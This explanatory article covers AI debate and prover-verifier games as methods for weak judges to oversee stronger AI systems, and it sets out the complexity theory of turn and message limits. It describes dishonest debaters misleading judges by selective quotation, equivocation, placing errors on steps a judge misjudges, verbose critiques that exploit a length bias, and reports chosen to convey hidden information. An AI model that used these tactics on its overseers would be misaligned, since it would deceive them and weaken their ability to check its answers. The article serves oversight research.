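# Time, Turn and Message-Length Limits in AI Debate and Prover-Verifier Games

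## The protocols and the limits placed on them

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that the supervisor could not answer alone. Two systems argue for competing answers, or one proposes an answer and the other attacks it, and a judge picks the winner. The judge is weaker than the debaters, and may be a person without their expertise or a smaller model. In training, the winner is rewarded, so the systems learn whatever style of argument wins. The method therefore works only if honest argument wins more often than deception. Debate is a form of scalable oversight, the supervision of strong systems by weaker ones. Much of its theory comes from interactive proofs, a branch of computer science in which a limited verifier questions a powerful but untrusted prover.

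Limits on time, turns and message length can decide who wins. A dishonest player may gain if the exchange ends just before the rebuttal, or if it runs so long that the judge can no longer follow the argument.

### Debate and its premise

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had human judges answer questions about stories of about 28,000 characters that the judges could not read. A judge might have to decide, for example, whether the captain in a science-fiction story knew that the cargo was dangerous. Two debaters who had read the story argued for different answers, and each could quote a few lines. The interface highlighted verbatim quotations so that debaters could not invent them. The honest debater is the one who defends the correct answer, and the dishonest debater defends an incorrect one. The transcript is everything they write for the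 judge.

A single expert could mislead this judge without saying anything false, by quoting the scene where the captain signs for the cargo and leaving out the later scene where someone swaps the crates. The judge can't notice the omission, but an opponent who has read the same story can, and has an incentive to quote the missing scene. The judge then only has to recognise the omission, which is easier than finding it.

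*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sets out the basic game. Two agents see a question and each gives an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. If the question is too large to show the judge, the agents may reveal small parts of it. The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

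In an example from Irving and colleagues, two agents, Alice and Bob, debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, Bob proposes Bali, and the judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Bob is right, a judge who stopped listening after Alice's objection would have chosen badly. Irving and colleagues therefore let the debate continue, even if the judge already feels certain, until one agent resigns because it expects that nothing it could add would change the judge's mind.

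Alice and Bob could also have compared beaches, temperatures and a dozen other destinations. The tree of all possible points and counterpoints is far too large for anyone to read. The debate follows a single path through it, because each statement answers the one before and an agent who switches to a new argument concedes the old one. If both agents are strong, each has steered towards the branch that suits it best, so the end of the path is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, an amateur can learn something about two professional Go players by watching one game and counting the score.

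Whether lying is harder than refuting a lie depends on the setting, as Irving and colleagues acknowledged. The judge may hold a false belief that no argument can shift, or one debater may be strong enough to tell lies that the other cannot refute. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) supported the premise on the same kind of story questions. Language models persuaded the judge more often when defending the correct answer, and this advantage grew with their persuasive skill. Stories suit the honest side, though, because a verified quotation can settle many disputes. The honest side has less of an advantage in tasks where the judge has to follow reasoning. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that a critic helps only if it can tell correct answers from incorrect ones better than the judge can. The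 kind of judge also matters. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate helped human judges but in most settings gave weaker models no comparable gain.

In a second form of debate, one agent proposes a solution and the other critiques it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) uses this form for mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. Which role is honest depends on whether the solution is correct. If it is correct, the proposer is honest and a critic that wins has deceived the judge; if it is wrong, the reverse holds.

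### Consultancy, cross-examination and prover-verifier games

In consultancy, a single expert argues for one answer, here that the captain knew, with no opponent. A coin toss decides whether the expert is assigned the correct answer, and the judge may ask questions before choosing. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a comparison for debate and as a worst-case version of ordinary training on human feedback, in which a model can learn to sound truthful to people who can't check what it says. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that everyday use has the same structure, since one person questions one model and decides whether to accept its answer. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) cautions about its own results that a consultant who is wrong half the time may be an easy baseline for debate to beat. A real assistant may be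 right far more often.

Cross-examination lets one debater hold the other to its words. Suppose the dishonest debater writes that "the captain had a warning". When asked for proof, it quotes a warning about the weather, but when asked why the warning matters, it argues as if the warning had been about the cargo. The honest debater can ask "a warning about what?" of a copy of its opponent saved before this point in the debate. The copy has not seen the later exchange, so it cannot choose the meaning that turns out to be convenient. If its answer contradicts what the opponent now says, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction. If it does not, the opponent is committed to one meaning, which the honest debater can attack. The questioning takes place outside the main exchange, so the judge reads only the lines that a debater quotes.

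*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses the same word for a related procedure. One debater writes out every step of a computation, the other points to a single step it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

Prover-verifier games train the judge too. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the original version, in which a limited verifier learns to give correct answers while a more powerful prover learns to persuade it of one particular answer, right or wrong. In one task, the prover had to convince the verifier that an image contained a blue plus sign. The prover learned to send the sign's coordinates, and the verifier learned to look there and reject the claim if the sign was missing.

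*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to language models and school mathematics. The prover plays either a "helpful" role, in which it is rewarded for correct solutions that convince a small verifier, or a "sneaky" role, in which it is rewarded for convincing wrong ones. The aim is legibility, meaning how easily a limited checker can tell whether a written solution is correct. In the story, the verifier would receive one written case about the captain and accept or reject it without seeing the rival case, so the game is closer to consultancy than to debate. A newer variant, in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), has one model solve the problem and trains another to turn its answer into something checkable.

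### What a designer can limit

A protocol is a set of rules that constrain the debaters and tell the judge how to evaluate them. Many of these rules set an amount, such as the number of turns. A turn is one message by one agent, and a round is one message from each side. Not all authors count this way. Irving and colleagues use "two round debate" for a debate in which each agent makes a single statement, which is one round by the definition here.

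The number of rounds and the length of messages together limit how much the judge can read. Khan and colleagues ran three rounds with 150 words per debater in each, so the judge read at most 900 words. Their consultants had three messages of up to 300 words, which gave the same maximum. If consultants had also been limited to 150-word messages, debate would have had twice the bandwidth (the amount of information that can reach the judge), and the experiment could not have shown whether the opponent or the extra text made the difference. For the same reason, adding a round without shortening the messages changes both the number of rounds and the total amount of text.

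Any of seven limits could tip a contest in either direction:

- Number of turns. Another turn lets the honest debater answer the latest falsehood and lets the dishonest one add a new one; *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes judges who find every new argument so persuasive that they side with whoever spoke last.
- Message length. When Kenton and colleagues set no word limit, critics grew verbose and won on almost all problems by exploiting the judge's bias towards long text, but the limits of up to 150 words that cured this also kept critics from explaining themselves fully.
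- Evidence shown. A small allowance stops a liar from burying the decisive line under irrelevant ones, and can stop the honest debater from quoting the context that gives the line its meaning. Michael and colleagues allowed 250 quoted characters in a turn of 750, so a round could reveal about 1.8 per cent of an average story.
- The judge's reading time. A hurried judge may miss a sound rebuttal, while one with time to spare may work through an elaborate false account and come to believe it.
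- The judge's queries, a query being one look at a single bit, place or fact. One look is enough if the honest debater can point to the error; if not, the look may land on a sound step and the lie survives.
- The debaters' computing time. More of it helps the honest debater search for flaws and helps the dishonest debater hide them. In an obfuscated argument, a long argument with a few hidden flaws, neither side can locate a flaw in the time available.
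- Who ends the exchange. A judge who may stop at will can cut off a debater who is stalling, or can stop before anyone has had the chance to correct a mistake, as happened in 33 per cent of the judges' errors in the debates of Michael and colleagues.

Theorists count queries in two different units. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the bits the judge reads from the transcript and input. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) counts the questions a protocol puts to human judgement, each of which may take a person several minutes.

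Michael and colleagues noticed that the dishonest debater often took longer to write a speech. To keep the judge from using this as a clue, they showed neither speech until both debaters had finished.

### Measures of success

Judge accuracy is the share of cases in which the judge picks the correct answer. When exactly one side is honest, it equals the honest side's win rate. For consultancy, Khan and colleagues average the judge's accuracy with consultants who have the correct answer and with consultants who have the incorrect one. A judge who believed every consultant would score 100 per cent on the first and zero on the second, for an average of 50 per cent, the same as guessing.

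In protocols with a proposer and a critic, accuracy can overstate the judge's skill. If three quarters of the proposed solutions are correct, a judge who approves everything is right 75 per cent of the time. Kenton and colleagues therefore tracked the Matthews correlation coefficient, which accounts for both kinds of correct verdict and both kinds of error and is less sensitive to an imbalance between correct and incorrect solutions.

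Completeness and soundness are stricter. In the definition that Anil and colleagues take from interactive proofs, a verifier is complete if some prover can always convince it of a true claim, and sound if no prover can ever convince it of a false one. A prover arguing that the captain knew must therefore have a winning case available if he did know, and no selection of quotations may win if he did not. For a debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require that the honest side can force the correct verdict against any strategy, so it must have a reply to whatever the opponent writes at each turn until the judge decides.

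Kirchner and colleagues think neither neural networks nor people can achieve perfect completeness and soundness. They ask instead that the helpful prover is usually correct, that the verifier usually accepts its correct solutions, and that the verifier seldom accepts wrong solutions from provers with limited training in deceiving it.

The order in which the players commit to their strategies also matters. Anil and colleagues proved that if the verifier fixes its decision rule before the prover chooses a strategy and before either sees the case, the stable outcomes of the game are exactly the complete and sound ones. If the prover commits first, it does best by sending uninformative messages, a failure they call "flood-the-zone".

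### Optimal play and observed play

A claim about what the honest side can force assumes optimal players, who never overlook a winning reply, but real players in experiments sometimes do. Michael and colleagues found that in 46 per cent of the judges' mistakes in human debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. Those losses may be weak evidence against the rules, since a better debater could have won under them. An honest win over an unskilled liar is equally weak evidence that the rules are sound.

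Irving and colleagues knew that no practical system reaches optimal play. They hoped that near-optimal agents would still try to be honest, missing some arguments without meaning to mislead, but they called this hope "far from a solid argument". So a limit that helps the honest side with one generation of debaters may hurt it with the next. When Michael and colleagues replaced their human debaters with GPT-4, the gap between debate and consultancy disappeared. One explanation they offered was that GPT-4 was not yet good enough at either arguing or deceiving.

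### Four classes of problem

Theorists formalize the judge as an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. An exponential running time, such as 2ⁿ, doubles with every added symbol and soon becomes impractical for any computer. Four classes of yes-or-no problem recur in the theory of debate.

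P contains the problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve alone. NP contains the problems where every "yes" answer has a proof short enough for such an algorithm to check, although finding the proof may be very hard. For example, a filled-in sudoku grid is easy to check. PSPACE contains the problems solvable with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input, however long the computation takes. One example is working out who wins a game of Go with a cap on the number of moves. NEXP is defined like NP, except that the proof may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check.

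Each of these classes corresponds to a protocol. A judge without help can decide the problems in P, and a judge who reads one message from one prover can decide those in NP. Debate allows the judge to decide problems in PSPACE if the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, and adding cross-examination extends this to NEXP. These results assume optimal play by debaters with unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues offered their version as an analogy and did not expect trained systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

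Each class contains the one before it. Theorists have proved that NEXP is larger than NP, but they only believe that NP is larger than P and that PSPACE is larger than both. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) put the chance that P and NP differ at 96 per cent on 24 November, the day after Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of an algebraic analogue. If P and NP were equal, the judge could decide alone anything that a debate with a fixed number of turns could decide, and only debates that grow longer with the question could add anything.

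## The number of turns in theory

In theory, each turn added to a debate lets the same judge settle a harder kind of question. To show this, Irving and colleagues use a polynomial-time algorithm, H, as the judge. H reads the question and everything the debaters wrote, then answers yes or no. Alice argues for yes and Bob for no. Both have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, but their messages must be short enough for H to read.

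### From one message to many

H can decide the problems in P without help and those in NP with one message from Alice. A reply from Bob lets H decide more problems, such as whether a smaller circuit could replace a circuit with 100 on-off inputs and always give the same output. Alice can draw a smaller circuit, but H has no time to test it on all 2¹⁰⁰ settings of the inputs. Bob has unlimited time, so if the two circuits ever disagree, he can name a setting where they do, and H runs both circuits on that one setting. Alice therefore wins only if her circuit gives the same output as the original on every setting.

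The answer is yes if there is (∃) a message *x* such that for every (∀) reply *y*, H accepts. A third turn lets Alice answer Bob's objection and adds another ∃, a fourth adds another ∀, and so on. Each turn moves the debate up one level of the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of complexity classes that starts with P and NP.

| Turns | When the answer is yes | Problems the judge can decide |
|---|---|---|
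| 0 | H(*q*) | P |
| 1 | ∃*x* H(*q*, *x*) | NP |
| 2 | ∃*x* ∀*y* H(*q*, *x*, *y*) | second level of the hierarchy |
| *n*, fixed | ∃*x* ∀*y* ∃*z* … H(*q*, *x*, *y*, *z*, …) | level *n* |
| growing polynomially with the question | the same, with more turns for longer questions | PSPACE |

Packing several turns into one long message doesn't work in general, because the order of speaking matters. Suppose Alice claims that for every whole number there is a larger one. If Bob names a number first, Alice adds one to it and wins. If Alice has to go first, Bob can name a larger number than hers, and she loses even though her claim is true. Theorists believe that every level of the polynomial hierarchy is larger than the one below, though nobody has proved it.

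The result in the last row of the table is much older than AI debate. In 1981, Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer proved in *Alternation* that games of this kind can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. Half of that result is that a debate of polynomial length in which both debaters see every message can't decide anything outside PSPACE. This is because a computer with polynomial memory can work out who wins by playing through the possible lines one at a time, remembering only the current line and a few notes on which lines it has already tried.

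### Halving a disputed computation

The other half of the result is more surprising, because a computation in PSPACE may take exponentially many steps, too many to write down. Each round of debate halves the disputed part of the computation, so the debaters don't have to write out every step.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the method by counting prime numbers. In a small case, Alice claims that there are seven primes from 0 to 15, but there are six. She splits her total into four below 8 and three from 8 up. Bob disputes the upper half. Alice splits that into one prime between 8 and 11 and two between 12 and 15, and Bob again disputes the upper half. She then puts one prime at 12 or 13 and one at 14 or 15. Bob disputes the last pair, and she says that 15 is the prime. The judge only has to add small numbers and check that 15 is 3 times 5.

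Alice could have chosen a different place for the false prime, but she had to put it somewhere, because if a total is wrong, at least one of its two parts is wrong too.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, write out the same procedure for any step-by-step computation. Take one of 2²⁰ steps, or 1,048,576. Alice claims that it ends in a certain state, where a state is everything in the computer's memory at one moment, and Bob denies it. Each round has two turns:

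1. Alice gives the state halfway through the disputed stretch.
2. Bob says which half contains an error, and that half becomes the disputed stretch.

After one round Alice and Bob disagree about 524,288 steps, after five about 32,768, and after 20 about a single step, which the judge checks. If Alice's final state is wrong, at least one half of every disputed stretch must be wrong, so an honest Bob can always pick a wrong half and win when the judge finds the error in the last step. If her final state is right, she gives the true midpoint each time, so the last step is correct whichever halves a dishonest Bob picks, and she wins.

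Doubling the length of the computation adds only one round. A memory of *s* bits has 2ˢ possible states, and a computation that returned to an earlier state would loop forever, so one that finishes takes fewer than 2ˢ steps. About *s* rounds are therefore enough to settle its result. This lets a debate with polynomially many turns decide any problem in PSPACE, provided that a state fits in a message and the debaters can run the computation themselves. In practice, some states are too large to describe, and debaters can run out of time to do the computation.

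### Stopping before the last round

Suppose the debate stops after 10 rounds instead of 20, when Alice and Bob still disagree about a stretch of 1,024 steps. Alice says these steps lead from one specified state to another, and Bob says they don't. A judge who can't run the whole stretch can't tell which of them is telling the truth.

Suppose Alice writes out the 1,024 steps and the judge has time to test only one, chosen at random. If a single step is wrong, the judge has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding it. A judge who gives Alice the benefit of the doubt will therefore accept almost all such lies, while one who sides with Bob by default will reject every true claim he disputes. Stopping early favours dishonesty in both cases, but the judge's default determines which debater benefits.

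The chance of finding the flaw falls quickly with each missing round. Stopping one round early leaves two steps and an even chance of finding the flaw, while stopping five rounds early leaves 32 steps. Running half the rounds therefore gives much less than half the protection.

The ten-round debate would have ended correctly with an eleventh round in which Bob could point to the bad step in Alice's list of 1,024. The judge would then know which step to check. Alice's list would be much longer than the other messages, though.

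### Fewer turns, longer messages

Alice can save rounds by naming more than one state at a time. If she names 31 evenly spaced states, she cuts the disputed stretch into 32 pieces, and Bob picks one. Four such rounds are enough, since 32⁴ is 2²⁰. If she names 1,023 states, two rounds are enough. The table assumes that each state takes 50 words to describe.

| Rounds | States Alice names per round | States in total | Words from Alice |
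|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 3 | 30 | 1,500 |
| 4 | 31 | 124 | 6,200 |
| 2 | 1,023 | 2,046 | 102,300 |
| 1 | 1,048,575 | 1,048,575 | about 52 million |

Cutting the number of rounds from 20 to ten increases Alice's text by only 50%, but cutting it from four to two multiplies her text by more than 16. Bob's choices add up to 20 bits in every case. With 20 rounds, he picks one of two pieces each time, which takes one bit, and with four rounds he picks one of 32, which takes five.

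The same arithmetic favours short turns when the total text is fixed. If Alice has 450 words, enough for nine states, she can settle a computation of ten steps in one message. With three messages of 150 words, the limit that Khan and colleagues used in their story debates, she can settle 64 steps, and with nine messages of 50 words, she can settle 512. Shorter turns help because Bob chooses which stretch to dispute after each message, and Alice uses her next words only on that stretch.

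For a computation of *T* steps and a debate of *r* rounds, Alice has to name about *T*^(1/*r*) states per round. A fixed number of rounds with polynomially long messages is enough if *T* grows polynomially with the length of the question, but not if it grows exponentially. A computation of 2¹⁰⁰ steps takes 100 rounds with one midpoint each, or five rounds with about a million states each. For longer questions, the messages in a five-round debate soon become too long for any judge to read. Halving therefore doesn't allow debates with a fixed number of turns to cover all of PSPACE.

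Extra turns also can't make up for a very small limit on total length. If the debaters write only 20 bits in total, there are about a million possible transcripts, and a computer could play through them all without the debaters' help. Goldreich and Håstad (1997) proved a similar limit for a judge who questions a single prover in *On the Complexity of Interactive Proof with Bounded Communication*. If the two exchange at most *c* bits about a question of length *n*, a computer that can make random choices could find the answer alone in time exponential in roughly *c* + log *n*, however many messages the bits are spread over.

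### One prover and no opponent

A prover with no opponent can prove no more in two hundred turns than in two. Babai and Moran (1988) describe a game between King Arthur, who has limited time and tosses coins, and the wizard Merlin, who has unlimited abilities and whom Arthur doesn't trust. Arthur sends random strings, and Merlin gives the best possible answers. Merlin must win with probability above two thirds if his claim is true and below one third if it is false.

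Babai proved in 1985 that an Arthur-Merlin game with any fixed number of messages above two has the same power as one with two messages, the first from Arthur and the second from Merlin. Babai and Moran later showed that the number of messages can be halved without losing power, even when that number grows with the length of the question.

The proof changes the order in which Merlin and Arthur speak. Suppose Merlin sends a ten-bit message and Arthur then runs 20 random tests on it. A true message passes every test, and a false one has an even chance of passing each, so any particular false message has a one in 2²⁰ chance of passing all of them. If Merlin sees the tests before he writes, he can look for a false message that passes them all. But he has at most 1,024 messages to choose from, so the chance that such a message exists is at most 1,024 in 2²⁰, or one in 1,024. Ten more tests would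 bring that limit back down to one in 2²⁰. Since Merlin gains so little from waiting, he can send his early message together with a later one.

This trick does not collapse the polynomial hierarchy because Bob chooses the most damaging objection in a debate, not a random one. No amount of repetition makes up for Alice having to speak before she hears it.

Each change of order also makes the messages longer. The University of Washington lecture notes *Arthur-Merlin Games* give this as the reason the method works only for a fixed number of messages. If every change squared the length, a 100-bit message would grow to 10,000 bits after one change and to ten quadrillion after three. Message length stays polynomial if the number of changes is fixed, but it can become exponential if that number grows with the length of the question.

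When the number of messages is small, having an opponent greatly expands what can be decided. For example, if someone falsely claims that a very large sudoku has no solution, Bob can refute the claim in a debate with one message, by filling in the grid. Merlin has no comparable message that would prove the claim when it is true. Babai and Moran use the collapse to derive a result of Boppana, Håstad and Zachos: if a single prover could establish all claims of this kind in a fixed number of messages, the polynomial hierarchy would shrink to its second level, which few theorists expect. By contrast, a two-turn debate in which the doubter speaks first can decide everything that Merlin can prove in any fixed number of messages.

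With polynomially many messages, a single prover can prove membership in any PSPACE problem, the same class that debate captures. In 1988 Babai and Moran knew of no natural problem that needed more than a fixed number of messages. A few years later Lund and colleagues and then Shamir proved the PSPACE result, which Feigenbaum (1998), in *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms*, calls one of the most highly acclaimed in the field. Their method turns the question into a polynomial and tests it at random points.

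The case for a second debater in long debates is stronger with human judges than a comparison of the complexity classes suggests. To build the polynomial, Arthur needs a precise formula for what counts as a correct step. He can consult a person's judgement but can't write it down as a formula, so the theorem fails when that judgement is the standard, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out in their 2023 paper. Halving still works, because the judge only has to say whether the last step is right.

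### Two provers questioned in private

In the debates so far, Alice and Bob read each other's messages. If the judge questions them separately, and neither hears what the other was asked or answered, a single exchange can settle the same problems as a very long open debate. Theorists call this a refereed game. *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation* (Kol and Raz, 2014) reports that Feige and Kilian showed in 1997 that one question to each prover and one answer from each is enough for PSPACE. With polynomially many exchanges, the class is EXPTIME, the problems that a computer can solve in exponential time. EXPTIME contains PSPACE and probably much more.

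Both players in an open debate see everything, as in chess. In a refereed game, which is more like poker, each player has to guess what the other knows and may need to randomize to avoid being predictable. The judge can use this secrecy to catch lies.

*Alternation in Interaction* (Kiwi, Lund and colleagues, 1995) gives the example of a voter undecided between a Republican and a Democrat. The Republican has stolen the Democrat's briefing book, so he knows how she would answer any question. The voter picks one of two questions at random and asks the Democrat, then asks the Republican how the Democrat would answer both. If he misreports an answer, he has at least an even chance of being caught, because he doesn't know which question the Democrat received. The voter in effect gets two answers from the Democrat while asking her only one question.

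If the Republican knows the Democrat's plan in advance, one private exchange with each side is enough for NEXP, a class at least as large as EXPTIME. Kiwi and colleagues also studied a version with answers of fixed size and very few coin tosses. In that version, one exchange reaches NP if the Democrat's answers follow a fixed plan that the Republican knows. If both may randomize, it reaches only P, which the voter could decide alone. These cases have the same number of turns but differ in how much one side knows about the other. Feigenbaum reports that if the prover arguing for yes cannot remember earlier exchanges but its opponent can, polynomially many exchanges reach NEXP, the class that debate reaches with cross-examination.

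Much less is known about games between these extremes. Gutoski and Watrous noted in *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers* (2004) that a fixed number of exchanges greater than one might give PSPACE, EXPTIME or something in between.

Kol and Raz found that rounds and message length trade off much as they do in halving. They studied circuits of depth *d*, where *d* is the length of the longest chain of operations that must happen one after another. With *r* rounds of private questions, the parties need to exchange about *d*^(1/*r*) bits, multiplied by a factor that grows slowly with the size of the circuit. For a depth of one million, the part that depends on *d* falls from a million with one round to 1,000 with two and 100 with three. Their protocol assumes that one of the two provers is honest and allows a small chance of error.

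### Judges who make mistakes

In all these results an extra turn can't hurt, because a debater with nothing to add can send a blank message and the judge can ignore it, though a human judge may not. The theorem of Irving and colleagues also lets the designer choose a different judge for each problem, since it only requires that for any problem in PSPACE there is some polynomial-time algorithm H under which the honest side wins. This doesn't imply that a particular person, with their own habits and blind spots, will reach the truth if the debate goes on long enough. For example, if a judge always sides with the last speaker, the outcome depends only on who speaks last, even after 20 rounds.

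Halving also makes the outcome depend on the judge's decision about a single step. Suppose the judge would misjudge one step in a thousand. In a computation of 2²⁰ steps, there are about 1,000 such steps. If Alice knows where they are, she can follow the computation correctly until a step where the judge would accept a wrong result, put her error there, and continue correctly from the false state. Bob will lose even if he finds the error and leads the debate to it. A dishonest Bob can likewise lead the debate to a correct step that the judge would wrongly reject. A judge who is right 99.9 per cent of the time on randomly chosen steps may therefore be wrong every time on the steps that dishonest debaters choose, and more rounds won't help.

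A different problem arises when judges disagree about whether a step is sound. The honest answer is then a probability, such as a 75% chance that a judge says yes. Alice can shift the probability at each step by one part in a million. No single step looks wrong, but over a million steps the shifts can add up to a different conclusion. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that their halving protocol works only for computations without randomness.

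Brown-Cohen and colleagues offered a remedy in 2023, but it needs far more turns. Alice and Bob go through the computation one step at a time, so 2²⁰ steps take up to 2²⁰ rounds instead of 20. At each step Alice states a probability, and Bob may stop the debate and send that step to human raters. The honest side wins at least 60 per cent of the time, and repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict raises that figure. The number of human judgements stays small only if slight errors in the probabilities have a limited effect on the final answer. The proof also assumes that the raters are right on average at every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether debate can work when the judge is wrong about some questions.

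## How much of the transcript the judge must read

A judge who reads every message has more to read with each added turn, but some rules let the judge skip nearly all of the transcript. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure how much the judge must still read. They define the Debate Query Complexity of a yes-or-no question as the fewest queries a judge needs to decide it while ensuring that the honest side can always force the correct verdict. Each query reads one bit of the input or transcript, and the judge can choose it based on the results of earlier queries. The debaters know the whole input and may write as much as they like.

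### Walking down a circuit

Suppose a Boolean circuit can answer the question. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which turns two bits into one. An AND gate outputs 1 if both inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1. The circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of its longest chain of gates.

Suppose Alice and Bob debate the output of the circuit (*a* OR *b*) AND (*c* OR *d*), where *a* is 1 and the other three bits are 0. Alice says the output is 0, and Bob says it is 1. An AND gate outputs 0 only if one of its inputs is 0, so Alice has to point to such an input, and she picks "*c* OR *d*". Bob must then defend the claim that this gate outputs 1 by pointing to *c* or *d*. The judge looks up the bit he names, finds a 0 and sides with Alice. If *d* had been 1, Alice's claim would have been false, and Bob could have pointed to a 1 whichever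 input she picked.

In a deeper circuit with alternating layers of AND and OR gates, the debaters keep moving until they reach an input bit. Each move is a single bit, left or right. The judge reads all the moves and that input bit, which takes at most depth + 1 queries.

This works well for shallow circuits but badly for long chains of gates. If a computation has a million gates in sequence, the judge has to make about a million queries.

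### Pointing to one faulty gate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid the problem by letting Alice write out the value of every gate in the circuit. Bob then gives the number of one gate whose value, he says, doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's number, looks up Alice's values for that gate and its two inputs, and checks whether they are consistent. Bob's number is log₂(circuit size) bits long, so the judge makes at most log₂(circuit size) + 3 queries.

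A good test case is parity, the problem of deciding whether a string of 1,024 bits contains an odd number of ones. An XOR gate outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, so a circuit of 1,023 XOR gates can compute the answer. The first 512 gates combine the bits in pairs, the next 256 combine those results, and so on down to a single gate.

Suppose the string contains 513 ones and Alice claims that the number is even. If all her gate values followed from their inputs, the last one would be 1, for odd, and Bob would only have to point to it. To avoid that, she has to write a wrong value for at least one gate. Bob finds a wrong value at gate 700 and writes "700" in ten bits. The judge looks up the two values that feed gate 700, which are 1 and 0, and sees that Alice has written 0 for the gate instead of 1. She loses after the judge has read 13 bits. If her claim had been true, she could have written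 the correct value for every gate, and Bob would have had no error to point to.

The count of 13 assumes the circuit has XOR gates. With only AND, OR and NOT gates, each XOR takes several gates, so Bob's number grows to 12 bits and the total rises to 15. Walking down the circuit would take 21 queries, because each XOR needs two layers of AND and OR gates.

The number of queries grows very slowly with the size of the computation. A circuit with a million gates takes 23 queries, one with a billion takes 33 and one with a trillion takes 43.

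### The fewest queries that could work

No protocol could do much better on parity. The judge's first query goes to a fixed place, the second to one of two places depending on the first result, and the third to one of four. Ten queries can therefore reach at most 1,023 different places, one fewer than the 1,024 input bits.

Suppose the judge can never read bit 500. Take two strings that differ only in that bit, one with an even number of ones and the other with an odd number. For either string, the dishonest debater can write exactly what an honest debater would write about the other. The two transcripts can therefore be identical, so the judge gives the same verdict on both strings, and one verdict is wrong. Parity on 1,024 bits therefore takes at least 11 queries. In general, a question whose answer depends on all *n* input bits takes at least log₂ *n* queries.

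Letting the judge toss coins barely reduces the number of queries it needs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a judge who is allowed to be wrong a third of the time still needs log₂ *n* − 3 queries, which is seven for this parity problem. With fewer queries, the judge can reach less than an eighth of the input bits for any given set of coin tosses. Each of the other bits yields a pair of strings that the judge can't tell apart, so the judge is wrong on more than 43 per cent of the strings.

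Proving that a particular problem needs more queries than this minimum is much harder. If a problem in NP needed log₂ *n* + 6 queries, every circuit for it would have at least 8*n* gates, because with a smaller circuit Bob could point to the faulty gate in fewer bits. When Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote in February 2026, the best lower bound proved for such a problem was about 5*n* gates. So proving that even one problem in NP needs six queries more than the minimum would be a breakthrough in circuit theory.

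### Any debate in about log *n* queries

The pointing protocol can also shorten the judge's work in a debate with many turns. Alice and Bob first hold the full debate on a question in PSPACE. Alice then writes out, gate by gate, the polynomial-time computation that the original judge would have used to reach a verdict from the full transcript. Bob points to one gate, and a new judge checks only that gate. The computation has polynomially many gates, say *n*³, so Bob's pointer is only 3 log₂ *n* bits long.

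This gives half of the main theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, which states that the problems a judge can decide with a number of queries proportional to log *n* are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. PSPACE/poly extends PSPACE by giving the computer an advice string of polynomial length, which is the same for all inputs of a given length.

The other half of the result is that a judge who makes so few queries can't decide anything more. A judge who makes *a* log₂ *n* queries can read fewer than *n*ᵃ different places in the transcript, even counting across everything the debaters could write. The debaters can skip any round the judge could never read, because each can imagine what the other would have said there. The remaining debate has polynomial length. The judge's procedure also fits in a table of polynomial length, which can serve as the advice.

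For an input of *n* = 1 million bits, the protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues takes 43 queries if the judge's circuit has *n*² gates and 63 if it has *n*³. They conclude that an input of this length takes only around 20 queries, however complex the problem, but 20 is the minimum.

### Long transcripts and short reading

The judge doesn't have to read all of a long transcript if the opponent can point to the flaw. A tight word limit on Alice could even hurt the honest side, since it might stop her from writing out the steps that Bob needs to inspect. But this saves no time if the judge reads the whole list anyway to form an impression of who is right.

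Reading less of the transcript also limits how much unrelated information a debater can convey, because a judge who reads 13 bits can't learn more than 13 bits from the debaters. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a debater can win with acceptable reports while choosing among them to convey something unrelated to the question. In a debate with many rounds, each report can lean slightly in one direction, and the total amount conveyed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

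How well this applies to real debates depends on several assumptions that Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as open problems. They assume that both debaters have unlimited computing power. For parity, Bob needs very little computing power, since he can run the circuit himself and compare. For a hard problem in PSPACE, he must also play the original debate perfectly, which may take exponential time. In an informal argument, he may know that Alice is wrong but be unable to find her mistake. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) calls it "tempting" to infer from the PSPACE result that people could supervise models that solve such problems, and argues that research on scalable oversight should start from learning instead.

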